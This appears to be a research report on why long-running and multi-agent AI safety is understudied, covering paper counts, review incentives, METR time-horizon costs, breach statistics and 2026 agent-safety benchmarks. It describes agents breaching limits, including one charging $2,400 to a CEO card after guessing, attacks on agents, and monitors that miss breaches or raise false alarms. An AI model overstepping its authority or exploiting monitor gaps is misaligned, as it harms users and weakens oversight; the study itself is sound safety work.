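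A language model sorted the safety papers into eight categories, one of which covered both single autonomous agents and groups of agents. Strauss and colleagues describe company research on agent safety as "notably absent", despite a boom in products that use agents. This strengthens the earlier finding, because their category is broader than multi-agent safety and their data extend eight months later.

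However, they give no exact figure for the category, and they excluded system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. They also searched for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", which would miss much of the older research on agents in games. Sorting each paper into a single category can also hide a topic. For example, they put several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, under alignment instead of under problems that appear after release.

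Strauss and colleagues found that the companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. They searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects that matter once people use a system, including medicine, finance, misinformation and false statements by models. Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with any of these subjects.

The differences between topics fit the view that companies look first at problems their customers notice. Universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 to 8). On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, universities published 28 papers and companies 24. Customers soon notice when a model invents facts, while misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. The numbers are small and come from keyword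 searches, so they are weak evidence at best.

But universities did not do much better overall. They have no AI products to protect, yet only 6 per cent of their papers dealt with the eight subjects. If commercial priorities were the whole explanation, the gap between universities and companies should have been wider.

Strauss and colleagues reply that outside researchers lack the data. Companies hold the records of what users asked, how models responded and what went wrong, and they seldom share them. This matters a great deal for the long-horizon premise, because a university group can put two agents in a simulated market but can't study what a company's agents did over a month of real work unless the company provides the records. Outsiders may neglect the subject because they lack data, even if their incentives favour studying it.

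Companies have the data but may prefer not to publish what they find, because records of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation by their own systems could help someone sue them. They might also neglect failures that arise between several developers' systems, because nobody will hold any one company responsible. Making developers liable would therefore give them a stronger reason to study a failure, but not necessarily to publish the results.

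The study also blames an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a focus on unlikely but catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction. It says this focus led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger and to pay less attention to how people use it. That may describe some of the companies' research, but concern about extinction doesn't have to have this effect. Critch and Krueger started from the same concern and concluded that researchers should pay more attention to situations with many AI systems and many owners.

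The eight subjects also do not include drift during long tasks or accidents between agents. The study is therefore indirect evidence that the long-horizon premise is neglected. It shows that the companies published mostly on pre-release models, while a premise about systems working for months depends largely on what happens after release.

### What happened to the 2024 forecasts

Delaney and colleagues thought companies would remain reluctant to study model organisms, but added that Anthropic had pioneered the approach and might continue anyway. Given that exception, more papers from Anthropic would be consistent with the forecast, and only a steady output from other companies would count clearly against it. Anthropic's 2026 experiment with agents that had conflicting goals is close to this approach, although it did not involve building a model to misbehave.

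The forecast for control looks better, at least if company practice counts as well as papers. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents resembles control, because a monitor can catch a harmful action whether or not the agent is well aligned. It also fits the one commercial benefit Delaney and colleagues identified, that control lets a company use models it couldn't otherwise trust. A count of papers would miss most of this work because it is part of the company's ordinary operations.

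The authors expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies built more autonomous systems, but they also expected some of the obstacles to remain. Both predictions have held up fairly well. Google DeepMind published a framework for understanding interactions between agents in 2025 and has since studied traps that agents may meet in hostile environments. *Distributional AGI Safety*, another of its papers, considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems. A framework can help researchers decide what to test, but developers running many agents still need the test results.

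In June 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for outside research on multi-agent safety. The announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), acknowledges that the company had spent a decade on individual models and that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation. According to the terms of the call, published in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders expect market forces to solve only some of the problems. They ask whether a market or incentive failure would keep companies from solving the problem an applicant proposes to study.

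So at least one leading company had seen the gap, and its funding partners attributed part of it to incentives. That is weaker evidence than an independent finding, because funders who want to fill gaps in the market have to believe that such gaps exist. The timing also fits the rival explanation, since the call came as organisations were starting to deploy agents that interact. But the funders planned to choose projects in autumn 2026, and the projects will last one or two years, so most of the results will arrive in 2027 or 2028, too late for companies that already rely on groups of agents.

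## Safety papers at three machine-learning conferences, 2019 to 2026

University researchers need publications, and in computer science, conference papers count for more than journal articles. If the need to publish steers researchers away from long runs and groups of agents, the effect should be visible at the three large machine-learning conferences: Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classified the 55,794 papers these conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 and found 2,328 on AI safety. Of these, 657 were about interpretability and 45, or about 2 per cent, were about multi-agent safety.

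### How a language model sorted the papers

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, classified each paper using only its title and abstract. The four classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the work.

The boundaries between the classes are unclear, as the post acknowledges, so the count of safety papers may miss some multi-agent work. For example, a study of agents that learn to cooperate in a game probably counts as general capabilities if its abstract doesn't mention safety. The count of company papers left out DeepMind's work on simulated agents in a similar way.

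As in that count, no category covers behaviour over long runs. The data therefore can't show whether papers on the long-horizon premise are spread across the 17 subdomains and the reliability class, or whether there are hardly any such papers.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three. It was meant to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but it also reports results by topic.

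| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find weaknesses) | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
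| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Silva's list of 19 subdomains, adapted from published research agendas, has no category for long-horizon safety either. This is mild evidence that the field doesn't treat it as a separate topic, although researchers can work on a question that has no label.

Silva checked the labels by having a second language model repeat part of the work. The two models agreed on a paper's broad group 85 per cent of the time. This is reassuring for the large groups but doesn't test the multi-agent count, because multi-agent safety shares a group with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that are hard for people to check. Scalable oversight has six times as many papers as multi-agent safety.

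The two classifications also disagree about the early years. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, but Silva found that research on understanding models made up more than half of the safety papers in 2020. The two classifications' shares for small categories differ by a factor of up to five, so the safest estimate is that multi-agent safety makes up roughly one or two per cent of safety papers at these conferences.

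### Whether multi-agent research is gaining ground

If multi-agent research was merely premature, its share of safety papers should rise once companies deploy agents in groups. The count of 45 covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether this has happened. More than nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. If the multi-agent share had stayed constant, there would be about four such papers from 2019 to 2023, seven from 2024, 14 from 2025 and 19 from the first two conferences of 2026. A growing number of multi-agent papers would therefore not mean that their share was rising.

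Silva's count is weak evidence that many of the 45 papers appeared in 2026. Silva found only 19 such papers at a larger set of conferences up to 2025, but the two models categorized papers very differently.

### Whether the counts measure effort

Control and model organisms have even fewer conference papers than multi-agent safety, but both are active research areas elsewhere. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which charts events in the field's history, shows recent activity moving towards interpretability, evaluations and control. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic pioneered research on model organisms. The counts of nine and five conference papers clearly understate the interest in these subjects, so the count of 45 may also understate the work on multi-agent safety.

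The three-conference study doesn't cover workshops, preprints, reports or blog posts, where much safety research appears. Silva also left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. The three-conference study very probably did the same, since its totals for 2022 and 2023 match Silva's figures for those conferences exactly. Both counts may therefore miss new safety benchmarks for groups of agents.

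Research can also stop counting as safety research because it succeeds. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method became standard practice and stopped being a safety topic. Research on cooperation between agents could also stop counting as safety research if companies need it for their fleets, as Critch expected.

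Even surveys that include blog posts tend to cover problems that people can already write papers about. Arb Research, which reviews the field's research agendas, tries to include early-stage work but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

Few control papers appear at the conferences. This weakens the claim that researchers neglect multi-agent safety, because a topic can have few conference papers even when there is plenty of work on it. It also gives some support to the idea that conferences suit certain kinds of safety research better than others. If so, researchers whose careers depend on conference papers have a reason to choose those kinds.

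### How the need to publish could affect the choice of topic

According to the publication argument, a doctoral student who tests a new way of making a well-known model ignore its safety training can finish sooner, satisfy reviewers more easily and get more credit than one who runs fifty agents on a shared code base for a month.

Each of these conferences runs once a year, which leaves time for a month-long experiment but not for many repetitions. The timetable is much tighter after submission. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers for ICLR 2025 wrote their reviews between 15 October and 4 November. Authors saw the reviews on 12 November and originally had roughly two weeks to respond, in a stage called the rebuttal.

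If a reviewer asks for another experiment, a student testing a new attack may be able to run it overnight, but a student whose experiment takes a month can't repeat it before the rebuttal ends. This could greatly reduce the second student's chance of acceptance. Kargaran and colleagues found that 56 per cent of papers whose average rating rose during the ICLR 2025 rebuttal were accepted, compared with 8 per cent of those whose rating stayed the same. Scores were also more likely to rise when authors supported their replies with evidence. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and Heo, 2025) likewise associates timely and substantive replies with acceptance.

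However, good papers may both attract higher scores and be easier to defend. It is reasonable to infer that long experiments put authors at a disadvantage, but neither study compared long experiments with short ones. Such a disadvantage would also give researchers no reason to avoid multi-agent experiments that take an hour.

Time pressure on reviewers could have a similar effect. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for papers that refute earlier work, points out that reviewers are unpaid, have only a few weeks and get little reward for careful reviews. It is plausible, but still conjecture, that a hurried reviewer finds a familiar table of scores easier to judge than an unfamiliar environment with fifty agents.

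**Baselines and reproducible comparisons.** There is better evidence that reviewers want a new method to beat existing ones, known as baselines. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) grouped the weaknesses that human reviewers and language models mention. Weak comparisons with baselines, small-scale experiments and poor statistics came up repeatedly. Complaints about baselines were particularly common in reviews by language models, while human reviewers more often criticised the analysis of computing costs.

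The review guidelines in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) include checks for weak or poorly tuned baselines and for missing comparisons with leading competitors. According to the guidelines, favourable reviews often mention code or clear implementation details, which help others reproduce a result.

The student with the new attack can try it on 500 harmful requests and compare it with three earlier attacks. If it succeeds half the time, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The student with the fleet may have money for only two month-long runs. If one ends in a serious failure, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 1 to 99 per cent, and there may be no earlier method to compare with. A reviewer could reasonably object to such small-scale evidence. Requiring more evidence may discourage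 research on the two premises, but it also protects readers from drawing conclusions from two runs.

Most published safety papers have the form these reviewers want. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics and 0.8 per cent drew on deployed systems, compared with 69 and 5 per cent of AI ethics papers. But these were all accepted papers, so the figures can't show whether reviewers rejected other kinds of safety research or researchers never submitted any.

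There is little evidence that researchers gain more career credit from papers with clear results on known models than from research on the two premises. In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader new to AI safety complains that most academics aim for novel papers that win citations and good jobs rather than for lower risk. This is an opinion, although the trader had collected nearly 4,000 papers. The collection grew by following citations from about 350 initial papers, so it favours work that academics cite.

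Working on safety does not seem to reduce researchers' citations. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the average safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. These averages don't distinguish multi-agent research from interpretability or measure effects on hiring or promotion, so the idea that researchers avoid the two premises because they expect less credit remains conjecture.

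### Safety grew mainly outside safety organisations

Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent of papers at the three conferences in 2019 (9 of 2,701) and 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 of 11,979). This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that academic incentives discourage safety research in general.

Most of the growth came from researchers with no known connection to dedicated safety organisations or their funders. The three-conference study searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for a fixed list of these organisations and funders, including the safety teams of AI companies. It found a connection for five of the nine papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable full text. The search missed an estimated 10 per cent of affiliations, far too few to change this conclusion.

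The size of the increase depends on the definition of safety. *Brainrot* (2026), which used a broader definition and a partly different set of conferences, put safety's share of papers at about 9 per cent in 2022 and 12 per cent in 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory estimates that safety makes up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. Even so, hundreds of researchers outside the safety organisations now publish on safety.

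Academic rewards could still influence which safety topics people choose, which is a narrower version of the publication argument. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming make up 73 per cent of the safety papers at the three conferences. Researchers can study each of these topics with a single model and an automated score. Newcomers who needed publications may have entered safety research through the topics most like their earlier work.

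But changes within safety research also fit the prematurity explanation. In Silva's data, research on understanding models fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, while research on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Silva links the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the release of chat models. If conference researchers study the systems that people use, research on long-running agents and fleets should come once people use those systems, even if academic rewards stay the same.

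Academic incentives also can't fully explain the neglect of multi-agent safety, because it was missing even from the papers that AI companies posted on their websites without conference review.

### Reviewers also reward novelty

The review guidelines that warn against weak baselines also describe being the first to tackle a problem as a primary reason for acceptance. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers credited highly rated papers with novelty. Papers on a neglected topic should therefore have some advantage, since it is easier to be first in a field with 45 papers than in one with 657.

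*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses 50,289 submissions from 2021 to 2026 to test how topics fare at ICLR. Ten fast-growing topics, each with five papers or fewer in 2023, had an average acceptance rate of 40.5 per cent in 2025, compared with 32.2 per cent for the whole conference. In 2026 the figures were 32.5 and 28.5 per cent. Ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly did worse than average in both years. This is good evidence that reviewers don't generally favour old topics.

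The study by Xu and colleagues is weaker evidence about the two premises because it selected topics that had attracted many submissions by 2025 and 2026, which excluded any topic that authors gave up on after early rejections. Several of the successful topics, such as mathematical reasoning, also offer problems with known answers, which makes comparison easy, whereas a month of work by fifty agents has no known answer to check it against.

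The closest topic on the list is agents based on language models. Submissions rose from 107 in 2025 to 318 in 2026. The acceptance rates, 29.9 and 26.1 per cent, were about two points below average, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few papers. Research on agents in general therefore seems to be accepted at close to the normal rate, though most of it may be about making agents more capable.

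ICLR allows a better test because it publishes reviews even for rejected papers. Researchers could compare the acceptance rate of submissions on long runs or groups of agents with that of other safety submissions. A clearly lower rate, with reviewers complaining about baselines or the number of runs, would support the idea that reviewing holds this research back. If the rate is normal but there are few submissions, the shortage must arise earlier, when researchers choose what to study. They might still be avoiding rejections that they wrongly expect, or they might lack the money, test environments or access to realistic agents that the work requires.

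## METR's time-horizon tests and the cost of long experiments

Money is the easiest of these obstacles to check, because some of the costs of testing agents are public. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. Its tests measure capability, so a model can score well without keeping to any limits. But METR has explained in detail why long tasks are hard to obtain, and a researcher testing the long-horizon premise would face some of the same difficulties.

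### How METR measures the length of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to:

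P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *H* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, that probability is one half.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish in an afternoon a task that takes a person 16 hours. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The long-horizon premise does count such a session as long, because a coding agent that makes small repairs for a month could forget its limits in the third week even if no repair took more than an hour.

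### Why long tasks are scarce

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR measured human times for five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Its previous suite was smaller but had measured times for six long tasks.

Adding more long tasks did make the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with 14 long tasks to 2.3 times with 31. The interval still ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

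Timing people on tasks becomes more expensive as the tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes an engineer a month, or about 160 working hours, and METR pays $100 an hour. Three successful attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $1.4 million, and failed attempts would add to that. This expense has affected which tasks METR includes as well as how many. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that very few of its tasks punish single mistakes, partly because this keeps down the expected cost of human attempts. A safety case often depends on single mistakes, such as one deleted database, so saving money has made the tasks less like the situations that matter most for safety.

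Long tasks are also harder to design. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. An engineer who works on something for a month asks colleagues questions, learns what the customer really wanted and changes the plan. A program can't easily grade the result of that kind of work.

METR's progress shows how long this work takes. METR reported in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that models could already complete many of its original tasks and that it was building longer ones. Three months later, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. The next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came in November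 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

AI can't yet take over much of the design work. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This was one exercise, but OpenAI's coding agents also struggled, succeeding in only 29 per cent of attempts to build environments for training and evaluating models.

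Not every long task may need a measured human time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The confidence intervals for the models' horizons widened by only 14 per cent, and the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10 per cent. Individual horizons were less certain, as they rose by 28 to 47 per cent after accounting for people's failed attempts. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* suggests cheaper substitutes for measured times, including using AI to judge difficulty and collecting data from ordinary work.

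The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily beyond that. He recommends checking this relationship again as test suites add longer tasks.

A safety test can avoid this problem because checking whether an agent keeps to its limits doesn't require knowing how long a person would take to do the same work. The test needs a reliable way to detect breaches and enough realistic work to keep the agent busy, which might be a month's worth of small repairs. METR's experience therefore explains the shortage of long capability tests better than the shortage of long safety tests.

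### What 3,000 clean months would cost

The required reliability is a bigger source of expense. METR reports the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50 and 80 per cent of the time, and says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon accurately would require many more tasks. A safety case may need a failure rate far below one per cent, which would take still more tasks to measure.

Suppose the software company wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 month-long runs end in a serious breach. If the true probability of a breach is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, and the company needs about 3,000 runs without a breach. At 30 days each, those runs total about 246 years of running time.

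A single breach would raise the number of runs required to about 4,700. If the monitor misses one breach in five, the company needs 3,750 runs with no detected breach, rather than 3,000.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of coding-agent work a day, at list prices, in October 2026. A Russian news report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the work at 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. Dividing the cost by the hours gives about $53 an hour, so an agent that works around the clock for a month costs about $38,000.

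| Failure rate to rule out, per month-long run | Clean runs needed | Total running time | Cost with one agent per run | Cost with fifty agents per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 2.5 years | $1.1 million | $57 million |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 years | $11 million | $570 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 246 years | $114 million | $5.7 billion |

These prices are rough. The $2,400 is a median, while the 5.7 workdays may be an average raised by a few heavy users, in which case an hour of agent work costs more than $53. If each agent cost the full $2,400 a day, the 3,000 single-agent runs would cost $216 million. But OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and smaller models are cheaper. The table also leaves out the cost of people who check whether runs were clean. At METR, several reviewers examine the attempts in which a model may have cheated, which is one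 reason about 1,000 runs that should take a day take one to two weeks in practice.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. METR's results suggest that repeating one task is much less informative than trying different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If breaches cluster in the same way, running ten tasks 300 times each gives much weaker evidence than running 3,000 different tasks. A suite can also be less varied than it looks. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from only about 80 families of similar tasks, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

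A university group can't spend $114 million on one claim about one model. A large developer might be able to, but would have good reason to look for cheaper evidence first. The expense is a reasonable excuse for not having proved the long-horizon premise to a high standard, but a much weaker one for not having studied it at all. Thirty month-long runs would cost about $1.1 million and could reveal a large problem. If one run in ten ended in a breach, 30 runs would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one.

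### When short runs can replace long ones

A company could instead run many short tests and calculate the risk for a month. Whether this works depends on how the failure rate changes during a run. Engineers describe this with the survival formula:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

S(T) is the probability that a run reaches hour T without a failure. The hazard, h(t), is the failure rate per hour at time t among runs that have not yet failed. The integral adds up the hazard over the whole run.

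If the hazard is constant, only the total number of hours matters, so 360 two-hour runs are as informative as one month-long run. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 per month, the company would need more than a million two-hour runs without a failure, which again add up to 246 years. Short runs would give the company its answer sooner and make the test easier to organise, but they would use just as much computing, so the test would cost the same.

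If the hazard rises during a run, short tests can badly understate the risk of long runs. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the time the agent has been working, so that half of all month-long runs fail. Then only about one in 187,000 two-hour runs would fail. If the company ran a thousand two-hour tests, it would have a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing no failures, even though half its agents would have a serious breach within a month.

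The hazard could also fall during a run, because an agent might be most likely to break a rule before it has learned how the code base is organised. Short tests would then exaggerate the monthly risk, and a company that relied on them would be too cautious. OpenAI's finding that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs makes a rising hazard more plausible, at least for breaches caused by forgetting. Short runs from a fresh start can't show whether the hazard rises or falls.

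### How interaction adds to the cost

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, the company's fifty instances form 1,225, and 1,200 agents form 719,400.

Suppose each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful interaction in a month, and the pairs are independent. The chance of at least one harmful interaction is about 4 per cent for ten agents and 71 per cent for fifty. To bring the risk for all fifty below one in 1,000, the company would need to reduce the risk for each pair to below about one in 1.2 million. Showing this by testing pairs separately would take nearly 3.7 million months of testing without a harmful interaction. Testing all fifty together 3,000 times would be far cheaper, but would still cost $5.7 billion at the prices above.

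The number of pairs is in some ways an overestimate of the work. Most pairs in a real fleet may never use the same file, and instances of one model with the same job are largely interchangeable. If the fifty instances are divided among four jobs, there are ten kinds of pair to study, including pairs in which both instances have the same job. But some failures need three or more agents, and a study of pairs would miss them.

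METR's test suite offers no evidence on these failures. In the passage Transformer quotes, METR says that none of its tasks involve other autonomous agents, and that cooperation or competition would probably make them harder.

A study can be useful without proving that a large fleet is safe for a month. At $53 an hour per agent, ten agents could share a code base for an hour for about $530, and a hundred such runs would cost about $53,000. An hour would be long enough for an accident like the missing login to happen. So the price of computing is a poor explanation for the shortage of small multi-agent experiments, although someone still has to build the environment and check the results.

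### Studies of models that companies have already replaced

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, found that a model stays at the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. A month-long experiment takes up 30 of those 49 days. If preparation and checking take one to two weeks, the time METR needs for its evaluations, the results arrive with five to twelve days left, even if the researchers start on the day of release and do every run at once. That is too little time for a month-long follow-up experiment.

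Research that depends on people can take even longer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on a single assessment of the pace of the company's AI development. Even short experiments can lag behind model releases. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. By the time METR published the results at the end of November, Anthropic had released newer versions of both models.

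This gives researchers a reason to prefer quick studies, especially if reviewers or funders want results on the latest model. It also disadvantages outsiders, because a developer can start a month-long test before release, while a university usually has to wait until after it.

However, a study remains useful after a better model appears. Customers may keep using the older model, and the safety case for their deployment still needs support. Comparisons between two generations also remain informative after a third arrives. For example, METR's pilot study found that people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Researchers could compare drift across generations too. If breaches became more frequent after the second week in three successive models, a company would need a good argument for assuming that the fourth was different. Researchers could also reuse the environment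 and breach-detection methods, which would make each later study cheaper.

### Cheaper ways to gather the evidence

A company can start all 3,000 runs on the same day and finish in a month instead of 246 years. This saves time but not money. The runs would occupy 3,000 agents around the clock, which is about as much agent work as 1,600 OpenAI researchers used in October 2026. The company would also have to keep the runs separate, since a fault in a shared server could affect all of them and make the 3,000 results little more informative than a single run.

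Engineers often run accelerated tests, such as heating a component so that it wears out sooner. A developer could similarly shorten a month-long test of an agent by simulating the work without the waiting. If the agent spends most of its time waiting for people to reply or programs to finish, the simulation could give it the same number of decisions in a few days. This should work for failures that depend on how many steps the agent has taken or how much it has had to remember, but it would be less reliable for failures that depend on the outside world, such as a password that expires or a new manager who changes the rules.

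A researcher could give an agent an invented record of three weeks' work and then watch only its next two hours. This would measure the hazard in the third week without paying for the weeks before it. Three thousand such tests would take 6,000 agent-hours and cost about $320,000. But an invented record might be unconvincing, and it would lack the agent's own small mistakes and shortcuts. Records saved from real long runs would be better. The researcher could restart the agent from each record many times, but those restarts would share the record's peculiarities, so a hundred restarts from one record would provide less evidence than one restart from each of a hundred records.

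These methods work best alongside some complete long runs. If the simulated histories produce about as many breaches in the third week as the complete runs do, researchers have some reason to trust the cheaper test. The AI Village, a public project in which several agents work together over long periods, shows that a small organisation can run a few agents for that long, but most safety benchmarks still use short runs.

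More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October 2026, and over a tenth were running at least 16. A thousand researchers who each used 46 agent-hours a day would accumulate as many hours as 3,000 month-long runs in about seven weeks. The company has already paid for this computing, so using it for safety research mainly adds the cost of recording and checking what the agents do.

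Such records can't replace an experiment. Many of the hours probably come from short sessions, which provide little evidence about the third week of a long one. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so a change in the number of breaches might reflect different work. And if no monitor notices a breach, the run would appear to have none. But a company could select its longest sessions, calculate how often breaches occurred in each day of work, and then pay for controlled runs where the records showed a possible problem. A developer whose agents already work for weeks at a time can do this for far less than $114 million, whereas a university seeking the same evidence would have to buy the runs or persuade the developer to share its records.

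## Test environments for long runs and groups of agents

Even with money and access to agents, a researcher testing either premise needs an environment with work for the agents to do, tools for them to use and a rule for what counts as a failure. Several research groups published safety benchmarks for "long-horizon" agents in 2026, and Anthropic has run groups of agents for hours at a time. These examples count against the explanation that nobody has built such environments, which could otherwise account for the neglect at both rich and poor institutions.

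### What "long-horizon" means in four benchmarks

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models in 1,072 scenarios. In each, an agent handles a professional task, such as closing a building permit, while a second model plays a user who pressures the agent to cut corners. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks such as booking tickets and managing files, with instructions that may be vague or malicious. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that order food and book travel by attacking them. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests models as monitors instead of agents. The models read finished records of an agent's work and judge whether the agent behaved safely.

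| Benchmark | Length of one run | Scoring rule | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, by Jia and colleagues | At most 4 turns | Did the agent do anything unsafe? | Unsafe in 47.1% of runs |
| LPS-Bench, by Chen and colleagues | Limit of 100 steps; 12 tool calls in a published example | Was every step safe? | Average safe rate of 28.7% with well-meaning users and 32.2% with malicious ones |
| Risky-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues | One errand, such as a food order | Did an attack make the agent break a safety rule? | Attacks succeeded 25–60% of the time, depending on the model |
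| ATBench, by Li and colleagues | 9 turns on average | Did the monitor judge the record correctly? | Best F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, 76.7% |

A turn in SAGE is one user message and one agent response, which may be a single tool call. The records in ATBench average about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. They are long only compared with earlier collections, whose records averaged five or six turns.

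Benchmarks described as long-horizon are no longer rare. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with 12 others and judged that five of those, all released between December 2025 and April 2026, require long-horizon planning. The rival explanation predicts such a burst, since companies were starting to deploy long-running agents at the time. But a benchmark can count as long-horizon when its tasks take only a dozen steps.

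The failures in these tests often have little to do with how long the agent runs. In one LPS-Bench case, a user asked the agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time". Claude Sonnet 4.5 found three groups of product leads and three cards, guessed which group and which card the user meant, and charged $2,400 to a card labelled "CEO Office". Across all 13 models, agents behaved safely in only 7 per cent of the cases that tested for such guesses. Guessing like this is a serious weakness, but an agent could do it in the first five minutes of a job.

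ATBench bears on the software company's premise that a monitor catches nearly all breaches. GPT-5.4, which had the best F1 score, caught 87 per cent of the unsafe records. Judging by its published scores, it also flagged about 40 per cent of the safe ones. If one record in 1,000 were unsafe, a monitor with these rates would raise around 450 false alarms for every breach it caught. There should be fewer false alarms in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues made many of the safe records near copies of unsafe ones. Even so, the result gives little reason to assume that a monitor can follow a month of work.

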